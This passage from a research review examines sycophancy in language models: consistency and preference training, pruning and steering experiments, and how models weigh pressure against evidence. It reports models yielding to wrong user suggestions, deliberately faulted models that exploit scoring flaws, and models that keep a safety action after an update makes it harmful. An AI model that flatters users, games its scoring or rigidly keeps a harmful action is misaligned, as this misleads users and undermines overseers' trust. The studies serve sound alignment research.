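Gupta and colleagues then used questions that a model got wrong when given no suggestion. They suggested either the correct answer or another wrong option, again placing the suggestion before the question or just before the options. They counted how often the model gave the suggested letter.

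| Model and version | Followed a right suggestion, before → after | Followed a wrong suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
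| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

The starting rates vary between rows because each row covers only the questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong. In every row, the two kinds of suggestion lost about the same amount of influence, with differences ranging from 2 points in one direction to 7 in the other.

The training targets help explain this. BCT trained each model to repeat its own answers to the clean prompts, but only 45% of Gemma's answers and 53% of Llama's were correct. Of the 239 questions where the suggestion was right, Gemma's target contradicted it on 144 and Llama's on 114.

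### The position of the suggestion

The effect of the training depended heavily on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. The table gives the percentage by which each version followed wrong suggestions less often than the original model, for suggestions at the beginning and at the very end.

| Version | Gemma, beginning | Gemma, end | Llama, beginning | Llama, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95.1 | 18.0 | 72.0 | −20.7 |
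| ACT | 92.0 | 9.3 | 92.5 | 7.1 |
| AttCT | 91.2 | 2.5 | 92.0 | 5.4 |
| RMCT | 92.4 | 38.2 | 97.3 | 61.5 |

The negative figure means that BCT made Llama *more* likely to follow a wrong suggestion at the end of the prompt. RMCT's effect looks much less dependent on position, but for Gemma this is partly because the model favored one answer. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on more than half of the test questions even without a suggestion, and a model that keeps answering D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B and C. Under a stricter count that allows for this, RMCT reduced Gemma's tendency to follow wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt by only 10%. Llama's result held up much better.

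When Gupta and colleagues compared only suggestions that originally had similar effects, ACT still removed 82% of Llama's tendency to follow suggestions placed before the answer options and 17% of its tendency to follow those placed after them. So the difference isn't explained by the fact that suggestions near the end of a prompt were stronger to begin with.

This matters for conversations, where an objection always comes after the question. These experiments used a single message, so they don't show how the trained models would respond to an objection in a later message. But a developer who tests only the position used in training could easily overestimate both how much the training protects the model and how much it weakens good corrections.

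The training also left in place the mechanism by which a few of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry a suggestion to the answer. Gupta and colleagues corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training by resetting these heads to the values they had without the suggestion. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

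### Attempts to make the training selective

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing BCT's targets. They called a result selective if the rate at which the model followed wrong suggestions fell by at least 5 percentage points and the rate at which it followed right ones fell by no more than half as much.

In the first variant, they shifted each target towards the suggested answer by the amount Bayes' rule gives for a source that is right 80% of the time. In the second, they used the answer key to keep the model's correct answers, replace its wrong answers with correct ones when the suggestion was right, and discard the remaining questions.

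Neither variant selectively reduced how often the models followed wrong suggestions. Averaged over all positions, ordinary BCT made Gemma follow right suggestions 38 points less often and wrong ones 30 points less often. The reductions were 28 and 19 points with the Bayesian variant, and 24 and 23 with the answer-key variant, so both variants mostly weakened the training's effect. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions.

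Placing the training suggestions at all four positions in the prompt instead of one extended the protection to suggestions at the end, but right suggestions still lost at least as much influence as wrong ones. On Llama, this variant also halved the protection against suggestions at the beginning.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on the same answers without any suggestions. This produced two thirds of BCT's reduction on the main test, so the suggestions weren't responsible for all of BCT's effect. The same control made Llama follow suggestions more often.

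### Is an equal loss a fault?

Gupta and colleagues treat the equal loss as a defect, since a good method would keep correct suggestions effective. But these suggestions are cues, which by definition give no valid evidence, even when they happen to be correct. The sentence "I believe the answer is B" is the same whether or not B is correct, so a model that doesn't know the answer should give it the same weight in both cases.

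In the earlier formula for testimony with four options, the factor 3*r*/(1 − *r*) depends only on the source's reliability, *r*, and not on whether the suggestion is right. If training makes a model act as though *r* were lower, the model will give less weight to right and wrong suggestions alike. In the training data, *r* was about 0.2, which gives a factor of 0.74. The suggestions were slightly worse than random guesses, so ignoring them was almost exactly right for those questions.

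Among the failed variants, the Bayesian targets assumed every suggestion was equally reliable, so they could favour right suggestions only where the model already leaned towards the correct answer. The answer-key targets rewarded following right suggestions, but nothing in the suggestions' wording marked them as right, so a model could learn to tell them from wrong ones only by working out the answer.

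A suggestion can sometimes prompt a model to check an option it had dismissed. A model that checked each suggestion would follow right ones more often, and losing that ability to stability training could reasonably count as damage. But models that must reply immediately with one letter have little opportunity to check.

The loss could also be real because users of an assistant are often more reliable than the suggestions in this training data. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.4 and the other three options 0.2 each, and a user who is right half the time says B. The user's statement triples the odds of B, so B's probability should rise to 0.43 and A's should fall to 0.29. A model that has learned to ignore users will stay with A and be right 29% of the time in such cases, whereas switching to B would make it right 43% of the time.

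To show such a loss, a tester would have to compare the same model before and after training, using messages whose strength is known. For example, the tester could tell the model that a source is right 25% or 90% of the time. With four options, 25% is no better than guessing, so the model can safely ignore that source, but ignoring one that is right 90% of the time would usually be a mistake. The tester could also supply a short calculation that the model can check, or two versions of a document, one with the relevant figures and one without. Training has done harm if the model used to respond appropriately to the stronger message and no longer does.

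Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna trained two much larger models, with 32 billion parameters, towards a target equivalent to BCT's. The trained models agreed less often with a user who suggested the correct answer. This shows that the effect isn't confined to very small models, but because the user gave no reasons for the suggestion, it's again unclear whether the models should have agreed.

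### When the message contains real evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the clearer case for harm in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They used direct preference optimization, rather than consistency training, to teach models to keep correct answers under pressure. They then gave the models actual evidence and measured how the training affected their use of it.

They tested four open models on four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (obscure facts), EX-FEVER (claims to label true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). The second message depended on the model's first answer.

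- If the first answer was right, the user named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?"
- If it was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. This was a passage from Wikipedia, an explanation of why the claim was true or false, or a worked solution.
- In another version of the second case, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, beginning with "I think".

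The first case measures how often a model yields when it shouldn't, and the other two measure how often it updates when it should. Before training, the average rate of yielding ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after a reference note, but only 40% to 56% when the note appeared as the user's opinion.

For each model, Ma and colleagues made 233 to 1,006 pairs of responses. In each pair, the preferred response kept a correct answer under pressure. They trained the model on these pairs and tested it on other questions. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for some of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

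| Model and dataset | Yielding to pressure | Correction after a reference note | Correction after the user's "I think" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, PopQA | −41.6 | −3.4 | −15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | −21.3 | +6.9 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |

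The first row shows the worst damage. On a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the untrained Llama-3.1 yielded to pressure 91% of the time and corrected itself after a reference note 80% of the time. If its rates on the test questions were similar before training, then after training it yielded about 58% of the time and corrected itself only about 26% of the time. In that case, it still gave way to most unsupported objections but now rejected most of the notes that would have corrected its mistakes.

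Training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations, but in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. In 5 of the 9, at least one updating measure fell by more than 10 points. In the other 4, the largest drop was between 1.2 and 5.2 points, which could be partly chance.

The three remaining combinations showed no trade-off. Llama-3.1 on PopQA and Llama-3.2 on TruthfulQA both improved substantially on all three measures. Gemma on AQuA yielded slightly less often without losing any ability to update. So learning to resist pressure doesn't have to make a model worse at using evidence, even when the training data contain no examples of good corrections.

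In the other four combinations, all involving Qwen3-8B, training increased yielding by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Qwen had yielded much less than the other models before training, so it had less room to improve. Ma and colleagues count these results as failures of the training, not as trade-offs.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone gave similar results. Yielding fell in 13 combinations, and updating got worse in 9 of them. This time Qwen improved on all three measures for TruthfulQA and EX-FEVER, which suggests that the damage depends on the training method as well as the model. Later sections cover Ma and colleagues' work on training both behaviours together and looking for a shared cause inside the models.

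These experiments are better evidence of a real loss than the tests with bare suggestions, because a worked solution gives the model a reason to change its answer. But every note supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly. Some of the fall in updating could therefore be a fall in gullibility, and only tests with false or irrelevant notes could distinguish the two. Ma and colleagues also calculated the rates separately for questions the model had first answered correctly and incorrectly, and training changed some of those first answers. For example, Llama-3.1's accuracy on EX-FEVER without a second message fell by 7.1 points. These changes may have affected the exact figures, but they are unlikely to explain a fall of around 50 points.

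### Training a sycophantic model to be consistent

If a model already defers too much, consistency training can have the opposite effect and make it defer more. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each of which they had deliberately given some fault. The training generally made models less likely to exploit flaws in a task's scoring and less broadly inclined towards harmful behaviour, but it increased sycophancy. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

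Africa and Mani made the sycophantic models by fine-tuning them on questions about greatest common divisors. In each training example, a user offered a correct answer and asked whether it was right, and the response confirmed it. The models learned to agree with users instead of checking the arithmetic, so they also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6).

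Most of the seven methods don't compare prompts with and without a suggestion. Some have the model write several responses, or revise or grade its own, and then train it on the result. If a model agrees with users confidently and reliably, training it on its own responses will make it agree more. Africa and Mani prove that selecting the highest-scoring of several responses makes a fault more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose a model confirms a wrong answer 70% of the time, and its confirmations always sound more confident than its corrections. If it picks the most confident of three responses, it will confirm the wrong answer 97% of the time.

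In their experiments, much of the reduction in the other faults came from fine-tuning on text the model had written, without any selection, but selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

Developers therefore can't treat consistency training as a safe default, because it can make a model keep a wrong answer or keep deferring to users, depending on which habit is already stable. This is compatible with the success of Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models and warned that consistency methods assume good behaviour on the clean prompt.

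### Safety responses that outlast the facts

Models can also persist with an *action* after the reasons for it have changed. Suppose an assistant managing a file server notices unusual activity and sensibly decides to wait for a human to review it. It then learns that the process responsible is encrypting thousands of files. Waiting is now dangerous, so the assistant should stop the process.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 released models on 351 safety dilemmas, each with four possible actions. In a second version of each dilemma, an added update made the originally safe action harmful and a different one best. When a model had first chosen the safe action, it chose that action again after the update 32.4% of the time on average. The rate for comparable changes to everyday commonsense questions was 15.1%.

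All 12 models were more rigid on the safety dilemmas, but to very different degrees. Qwen3-32B kept the outdated action 16.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 43.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B 77.6%. The models often understood what had changed. Choi and Kwon asked three of the models to predict the result of the outdated action. In cases where the models had chosen that action, they correctly predicted the harm 84.7% of the time.

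The study doesn't show whether safety training causes this, because it compares two kinds of task, not the same model before and after safety training. The tasks may also differ in other ways, such as how much is at stake. When Choi and Kwon matched safety and non-safety scenarios for format and length, the difference for four models was 11.9 points, compared with 17.4 in the main comparison. The matched scenarios could still have differed in their stakes.

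Some of the rigidity could also be reasonable caution. An attacker who wants an assistant to do something dangerous might invent an emergency to justify it. When Choi and Kwon told seven models that the update was unverified, the average rate of keeping the original action rose from 25.0% to 44.4%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Telling the models that the update was verified lowered the average only slightly, to 22.5%. Models rarely kept the outdated action in a separate set of 24 scenarios where the new information came from sensors and monitoring software. They may therefore have treated some of the written updates as unreliable, which isn't the same mistake as accepting an update and ignoring it.

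## Why do resisting pressure and accepting evidence rise and fall together?

When Ma and colleagues trained models to withstand pressure, most of the successful runs also made the models worse at accepting evidence. One explanation is that yielding to pressure and accepting evidence depend on the same mechanisms inside the model, so weakening one weakens the other. Another is that the link comes partly from how researchers test models, usually by requiring an immediate answer. A model that can't work through the question has little basis for its answer except who is speaking and how willing it is to change. Both explanations could be partly true. Developers would need training that separates the two behaviours if the mechanisms are shared, but letting the model reason before it answers may be enough if the tests create the link.

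### Models that resist users also resist better sources

The case for a shared mechanism starts with *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, which compared how often models followed a user and a credible source. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the credible source 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. The suggestion was right and the model's first answer wrong on half of the questions, and the model's first answer was right and the suggestion wrong on the rest.

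Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test that measured only deference to users. But it also did not adopt most of the credible suggestions, half of which were correct.

This pattern could arise without a shared mechanism. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad point out that a model that holds its first answers firmly will resist everyone. General ability may also play a part. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that more accurate models were less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.73), and that more sycophantic models corrected themselves less often when the user's opinion was wrong (−0.65). A willingness to change therefore doesn't always bring more corrections. Part of the second correlation is automatic, because a model that adopts the user's wrong answer can't also give the right one.

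To rule out differences between models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also changed one model at a time. They added a system prompt that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, and steered the activations of two small open models. Both measures reduced how often models followed the user and how often they followed credible sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

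The result for prompts could come from the model following its instructions. One of the prompts told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. Most of the sources' claims reached the model inside the user's message, as in "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is B", so the model could reasonably treat those as hypotheses too. This explanation doesn't apply to steering, which gives the model no instruction.

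### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked directly for shared mechanisms by removing a few of the weights that support sycophancy and checking what else changed. They did this separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

1. They collected 512 cases in which the model gave up a right answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
2. For each weight *w*, they estimated how setting it to zero would affect those responses. If ℓ is the negative log-probability of a response, the estimated change in ℓ is −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, averaged over the cases. A positive value means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely.
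3. They made the same estimate, ignoring its sign, for 512 ordinary questions and instructions. In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights that mattered most for these.
4. They ranked the remaining weights by the estimate from step 2 and set the top 1,000 to zero.

For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.04, the estimated change is 0.02, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic response about 2% less likely. The 1,000 weights are about one in ten million of the eligible weights. None of the examples used to choose them contained an outside source or a correct suggestion.

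On new questions with the same wordings, Llama now gave way to the user 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% instead of 51.3%. As a control, the researchers zeroed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices, which left the rates at 57.4% and 50.8%. The targeted removal did little general damage, as no score on 12 standard tests fell by more than 3.7 points. Two of those tests required the models to learn what arbitrary labels meant from examples in the prompt, so the models could still use their context in other ways.

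Removing the weights also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources. The table shows how much a suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, on average, before and after removal.

| Suggestion | Llama, from the user | Llama, from a reliable source | Qwen, from the user | Qwen, from a reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model was wrong | 5.9 → 3.0 | 6.1 → 2.9 | 19.1 → 13.3 | 24.9 → 18.7 |
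| Wrong answer, when the model was right | 5.6 → 3.6 | 6.5 → 3.9 | 16.4 → 9.4 | 25.0 → 15.9 |

In Llama, correct suggestions lost 50% of their push when they came from the user and 53% when they came from a source. In Qwen, they lost 30% and 25%. So weights chosen only for their role in sycophancy also helped the models accept good corrections. Suppose Llama gave the correct option a probability of 0.1. The original average push from a source would raise that probability to 0.98, while the reduced push would raise it only to 0.66.

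It's less clear how much harm this did. By the earlier formula for testimony with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds by 27, a push of 3.3. Llama originally moved almost twice that far for reliable sources, and nearly as far for a user's bare opinion. The removal therefore brought Llama's average response to reliable sources closer to what they warranted, although Llama then corrected fewer of its mistakes. The comparison is rough, because only some of the sources came with a stated accuracy of 90%.

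The removed weights may also do different jobs in the two models. In Llama, removing them reduced the effect of messages that named an answer by 35% to 53%, but reduced the effect of messages that only cast doubt on an answer by 11% to 17%. Many of those weights may help the model adopt whichever option the text mentions. That would fit the finding by Yao and colleagues that "One of the listed options is B" has much of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In Qwen, the effect of doubts fell by 34% to 41%, about as much as the effect of suggestions, so this can't fully explain the Qwen results.

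Finally, the researchers chose a second set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. About a third of these weights were also in the set chosen for sycophancy (30.2% in Qwen and 38.8% in Llama). A set chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1%, so the overlap doesn't come from weights that help with any factual question. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, the sycophancy sets shared 70% of their weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama. The overlap between sycophancy and updating on sources is less than half as large, which is good evidence that the two behaviors partly share a mechanism.

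### Shared neurons and steering directions

Ma and colleagues searched for shared machinery among whole neurons and attention heads, in the same four open models. They estimated how much each component's response to the user's second message shifted the model between the right answer and a wrong one:

score = (activity with the message − activity without it) × ∂*m*/∂(activity), where *m* = log [p(right answer) / p(wrong answer)]

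On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that scored highest when pressure threatened a right answer were also among the 50 that scored highest when a reference note corrected a wrong one, depending on the model. The corresponding lists of attention heads had 26 to 35 heads in common. Across all four datasets, the overlap between neurons ranged from 38% to 90%, while two random lists would share less than 0.03%.

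Random lists are a weak comparison, though, because some neurons probably help turn any conclusion into an answer, and these would score highly for both kinds of message. Comparing against a list for factual recall, like the one Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used, would have shown how much of the overlap such neurons explain.

Ma and colleagues also measured the average change in each model's internal activity after pressure and after evidence. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two changes pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions). Some of this similarity could come from receiving any second message, because the baseline had no second message. A neutral follow-up, such as "Please repeat your answer", would have been a better baseline.

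Such cosines can mislead in other ways. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a cosine of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. Lee then shuffled the labels at random, still got values of 0.6 to 0.9, and withdrew the measurement. Ma and colleagues constructed their directions differently, so Lee's result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute theirs.

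If two directions overlap, removing the shared part might let developers control one behaviour at a time. Ma and colleagues tried this by subtracting from each direction its component along the other, then steering the model with what remained. They called a setting selective if the model yielded no more often than before and got better at accepting evidence from both a note and the user. The subtraction raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. This gain is modest, especially since the test had only 120 questions and several of the improvements amount to one extra answer. The largest selective improvement came from steering Gemma's attention heads without the subtraction, which reduced yielding by 10.3 percentage points and raised the two measures of updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

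Other experiments suggest that models represent agreement with a user's true claims differently from agreement with false ones, or sycophantic agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions that represent each kind of agreement inside a model. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but almost unrelated by layer 25, at 0.07. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average and the other behaviours by only about 1 point.

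But Vennemeyer and colleagues built these tests from questions whose answers the model already knew, so the model could tell true claims from false ones by comparing them with its own answer. A model that needs correcting has no right answer to compare with, so their result doesn't show that models can tell a good correction from pressure.

Steering may not be able to separate sycophantic agreement from agreement with facts, even when a model represents the two differently. Buchan (2026) found in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* that they occupied distinct regions of activity in Llama-3-8B. Steering the model away from agreement cut its sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also cut its agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

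### What changes when the model can write a full reply

The main evidence that testing creates part of the link comes from Lee's study, which varied how much a model could write before giving its final answer. Lee tested three sizes of Qwen3 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on multiple-choice questions. Each model first chose an option without reasoning. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replied freely up to a fixed number of tokens, and Lee determined its final choice from the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters.

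A reply of 96 tokens is roughly 70 words. Qwen3-4B's median reply was 396 tokens when it could write up to 1,024, so the 96-token limit cut most replies off partway through. The table compares short and full replies to the same questions.

| Model and questions | Right answers abandoned, short → full | Wrong answers corrected, short → full | Change in accuracy, short → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU (exam questions) | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 |
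| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC (school science) | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU (short = 256 tokens) | 16.9% → 19.7% | 27.3% → 33.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 |

For the Qwen models, full replies roughly doubled or tripled the corrections but had much less effect on the share of right answers abandoned. A test that allowed only short replies would have missed most of this benefit. Such a test can also miss the harm, since OLMo-2 abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it could reply in full but never changed an answer when Lee made it answer the challenge without writing a reply first.

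Lee also tested whether a single tendency to change answers drives both behaviours. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just after the challenge to predict which *wrong* answers the model would correct, then used the same classifier to predict which *right* answers it would abandon. Lee scored these predictions by the probability that the classifier ranks an abandoned answer above a kept one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

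With short replies, the classifier scored 0.57 to 0.69 across three models, so the two behaviours shared an internal signal. With full replies, it scored 0.41 to 0.49 for Qwen3-4B, and in all three models it added nothing to what the model's confidence in its first answer already predicted. Lee recorded the internal activity before the reply began, so the difference must come from what the model wrote afterwards. This fits *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found in three open models that the tendency towards sycophancy shifts during reasoning and isn't fixed when the model reads the prompt.

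Steering changed the two behaviours together. In Qwen3-4B, one setting cut the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, leaving accuracy unchanged. However, Lee read these answers without letting the model reason. The steering might have been more selective with full replies, but Lee didn't test that.

### When does a bare challenge help?

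Whether a challenge raises accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. After the challenge, the model has kept *a*(1 − *k*) and gained (1 − *a*)*c*, so its accuracy has changed by:

change = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The challenge helps if this is positive, which means that *c* must be greater than *ac* + *ak*. Dividing by *c* + *k* gives Lee's break-even rule:

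a challenge helps if and only if *a* < *c*/(*c* + *k*)

Qwen3-4B initially answered 660 of 1,000 MMLU questions correctly. When challenged, with full replies, it abandoned 13.6% of those answers (about 90) and corrected 43.2% of the other 340 (about 147), for a net gain of 57 answers, or 5.7 percentage points. Its break-even accuracy was 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76.1%, above its initial accuracy of 66.0%. With short replies, the break-even accuracy was 59.4%, below its initial accuracy, so the same challenge lowered its score.

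The rule is an accounting identity, so it can't predict the effect of a challenge on questions where *c* and *k* are unknown. The two rates can vary a lot from one set of questions to another. On the easier ARC questions, Qwen3-4B's break-even accuracy was 93.2%.

The rule does show why challenges become riskier as models improve. A model with the same *c* and *k* as Qwen3-4B but a first-answer accuracy of 95% would lose about 11 points when challenged. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) asked four leading models "Are you sure?" after they answered 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 10 wrong answers and abandoned 9 right ones, so its number of right answers rose from 131 to 132. Another model's fell from 133 to 67.

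Lee's gains also don't show that the challenge itself helped, because the models gave their first answers without reasoning and could reason only after the challenge. A neutral request to work through the question might have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy just as much, perhaps without the 90 abandoned answers.

### Weighing the two explanations

The pruning experiment is the strongest evidence for shared machinery, because it intervenes on the model and includes good controls. But like most of the internal evidence, it comes from small open models that had to answer immediately. The table lists what each study tested.

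| Study | Models | Room to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, comparison of models | Four commercial, two open (7–8 billion parameters) | Told to return only a letter; no reasoning setting reported |
| Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, pruning | Two open (7–8 billion) | Told to answer with one letter |
| Ma and colleagues, internal analysis | Four open (3–8 billion) | Measured from the probabilities of fixed answers |
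| Lee, reply length | Four open (1.7–8 billion) | Up to 1,024 tokens, with Qwen3's built-in thinking mode off |

A commercial model told to return only a letter may still reason privately first, so comparing Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 can't show whether reasoning weakens the link.

Reasoning can change how often leading models yield. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, two of the four commercial models in the comparison by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. On hard logic puzzles, a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. With reasoning off, Sonnet 5 ended up adopting it 19.2% of the time and Luna 12.5%. At maximum reasoning, neither ever did. Much of the yielding with reasoning off seems to have come from models being unable to solve the puzzles reliably. Across eight models with reasoning off, the rate of adopting the wrong answer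 was 35.5% on hard puzzles that a model couldn't reliably solve and 3.5% on those it could.

This supports the idea that short answers exaggerate yielding, but it doesn't show that reasoning separates yielding from accepting evidence. Yang and colleagues never offered the models a good correction, and at maximum reasoning the models made almost no mistakes on these puzzles for a user to correct. Lee's study doesn't show this either, because its challenge contained no evidence. A "correction" there means the model solved the question again, not that it recognised a good reason.

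Most plausibly, each explanation is right for a different kind of question. If a model can check the answer, writing a full reply lets it do so instead of relying on a general readiness to change, and the link between resisting pressure and accepting evidence should weaken. But if a professor and a user disagree about an obscure fact, more thought gives the model no new evidence. It still has to decide how much weight each speaker deserves, so any mechanism that handles both speakers together would still matter.

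Researchers could test this by combining the two designs. They would give an original model and its pruned version the same questions, once with immediate answers and once with full reasoning, allowing the same reasoning for first and final answers. After the first answer, the user would send one of five messages:

- a bare objection
- a neutral request to check the answer
- a sound calculation
- a similar calculation with a flaw
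- a claim from a source of stated accuracy, on a fact the model can't check.

If shared machinery limits the model even when it reasons, the pruned version should accept fewer sound calculations than the original, whether its replies are short or full. If short replies create the link, the pruned version should accept as many sound calculations as the original when it replies in full, and still resist bare objections better. The flawed calculations would show whether a model accepts evidence because it has checked it. Outsiders can't remove weights from commercial models, but they can repeat the comparison of system prompts with reasoning off and at maximum, and see whether the correlation of 0.87 remains.

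## Can a model be trained to change its answer only for good reason?

Researchers have trained small models to change their answers only for good reason when the text makes clear how much weight each message deserves. There is little evidence that this skill carries over to ordinary messages, which rarely make that clear.

### Training on both kinds of persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early attempt in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. When it was the persuader, its prompts told it to use logic, emotion or a show of credibility. When it was the listener, they told it to be accepting or resistant. The alternatives branched into a tree of possible conversations, and each reply received a score:

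score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, + the scores of the replies that follow directly from it

Suppose a model has named the right singer and its partner names the wrong one. If holding firm gives a correct answer and leads to two more, that reply scores 3. If giving in leads to no correct answers, that reply scores 0. The two replies then form a training pair, with holding firm marked as better. When the model starts out wrong, the same scoring favours giving in.

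Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained one version of each model on an equal mix of the two kinds of pair, using SFT followed by DPO. They trained other versions only to resist or only to accept. The table shows how often two Llama 3.1 models ended with the right answer on new debates.

| Model and training | After misleading persuasion | After helpful persuasion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 27% | 59% | 43% |
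| Trained only to resist | 55% | 19% | 37% |
| Trained only to accept | 28% | 57% | 43% |
| Trained on both | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| 70 billion parameters, untrained | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Trained only to resist | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Trained only to accept | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Trained on both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Resistance training alone removed most of both models' ability to accept help. It also didn't make the larger model more resistant, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Training on both kinds of pair improved both resistance and the ability to accept help. It also kept the larger model's accuracy from falling sharply when someone asked "Are you sure?", a question that had previously cut it from 73% to 40%.

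Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked at how the trained 8-billion-parameter model decided when to switch. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave its own answer and the rival answer. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This works well when a model can recognise a right answer it failed to produce, but it doesn't help with an obscure fact, where the model has to rely on who is speaking.

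### Why labels have to depend on reliability

Later work considered the reliability of the source. Yang and Yeung argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that much training against sycophancy can't teach a model to take reliability into account, because the training labels don't depend on it.

Their test items give a model several clues about a hidden fact with two possible values. Each clue has a stated reliability, so the right credence is known exactly. A second message then contradicts the model's answer. This message either applies pressure without evidence, comes from a reliable source, or comes from a source that is uninformative because it is right half the time. The model should switch only for the reliable source.

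The usual training pairs cover only the first two cases, rewarding a model for keeping its answer after a bare assertion and for changing it after testimony. A model that follows all testimony does as well on these pairs as one that follows only reliable testimony, so training on them doesn't favor the second. Yang and Yeung trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly, varying the weight of the pairs that reward changing an answer.

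| Weight on switching | Switched for a reliable source | Rejected an uninformative source | Resisted bare pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67% | 52% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |

As the weight rises, the model accepts reliable sources more often but rejects uninformative ones less often, and no setting of the weight makes it do both well. The untrained model could tell the two kinds of source apart to some extent, and training removed that ability. This result comes from one model and one set of artificial items, but the reasoning behind it is general. It fits the failure of the Bayesian targets that Gupta and colleagues tried in consistency training, which treated every suggestion as equally reliable. Balanced persuasion training probably avoided this problem because the models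 could partly judge the trivia answers for themselves.

### Teaching a threshold

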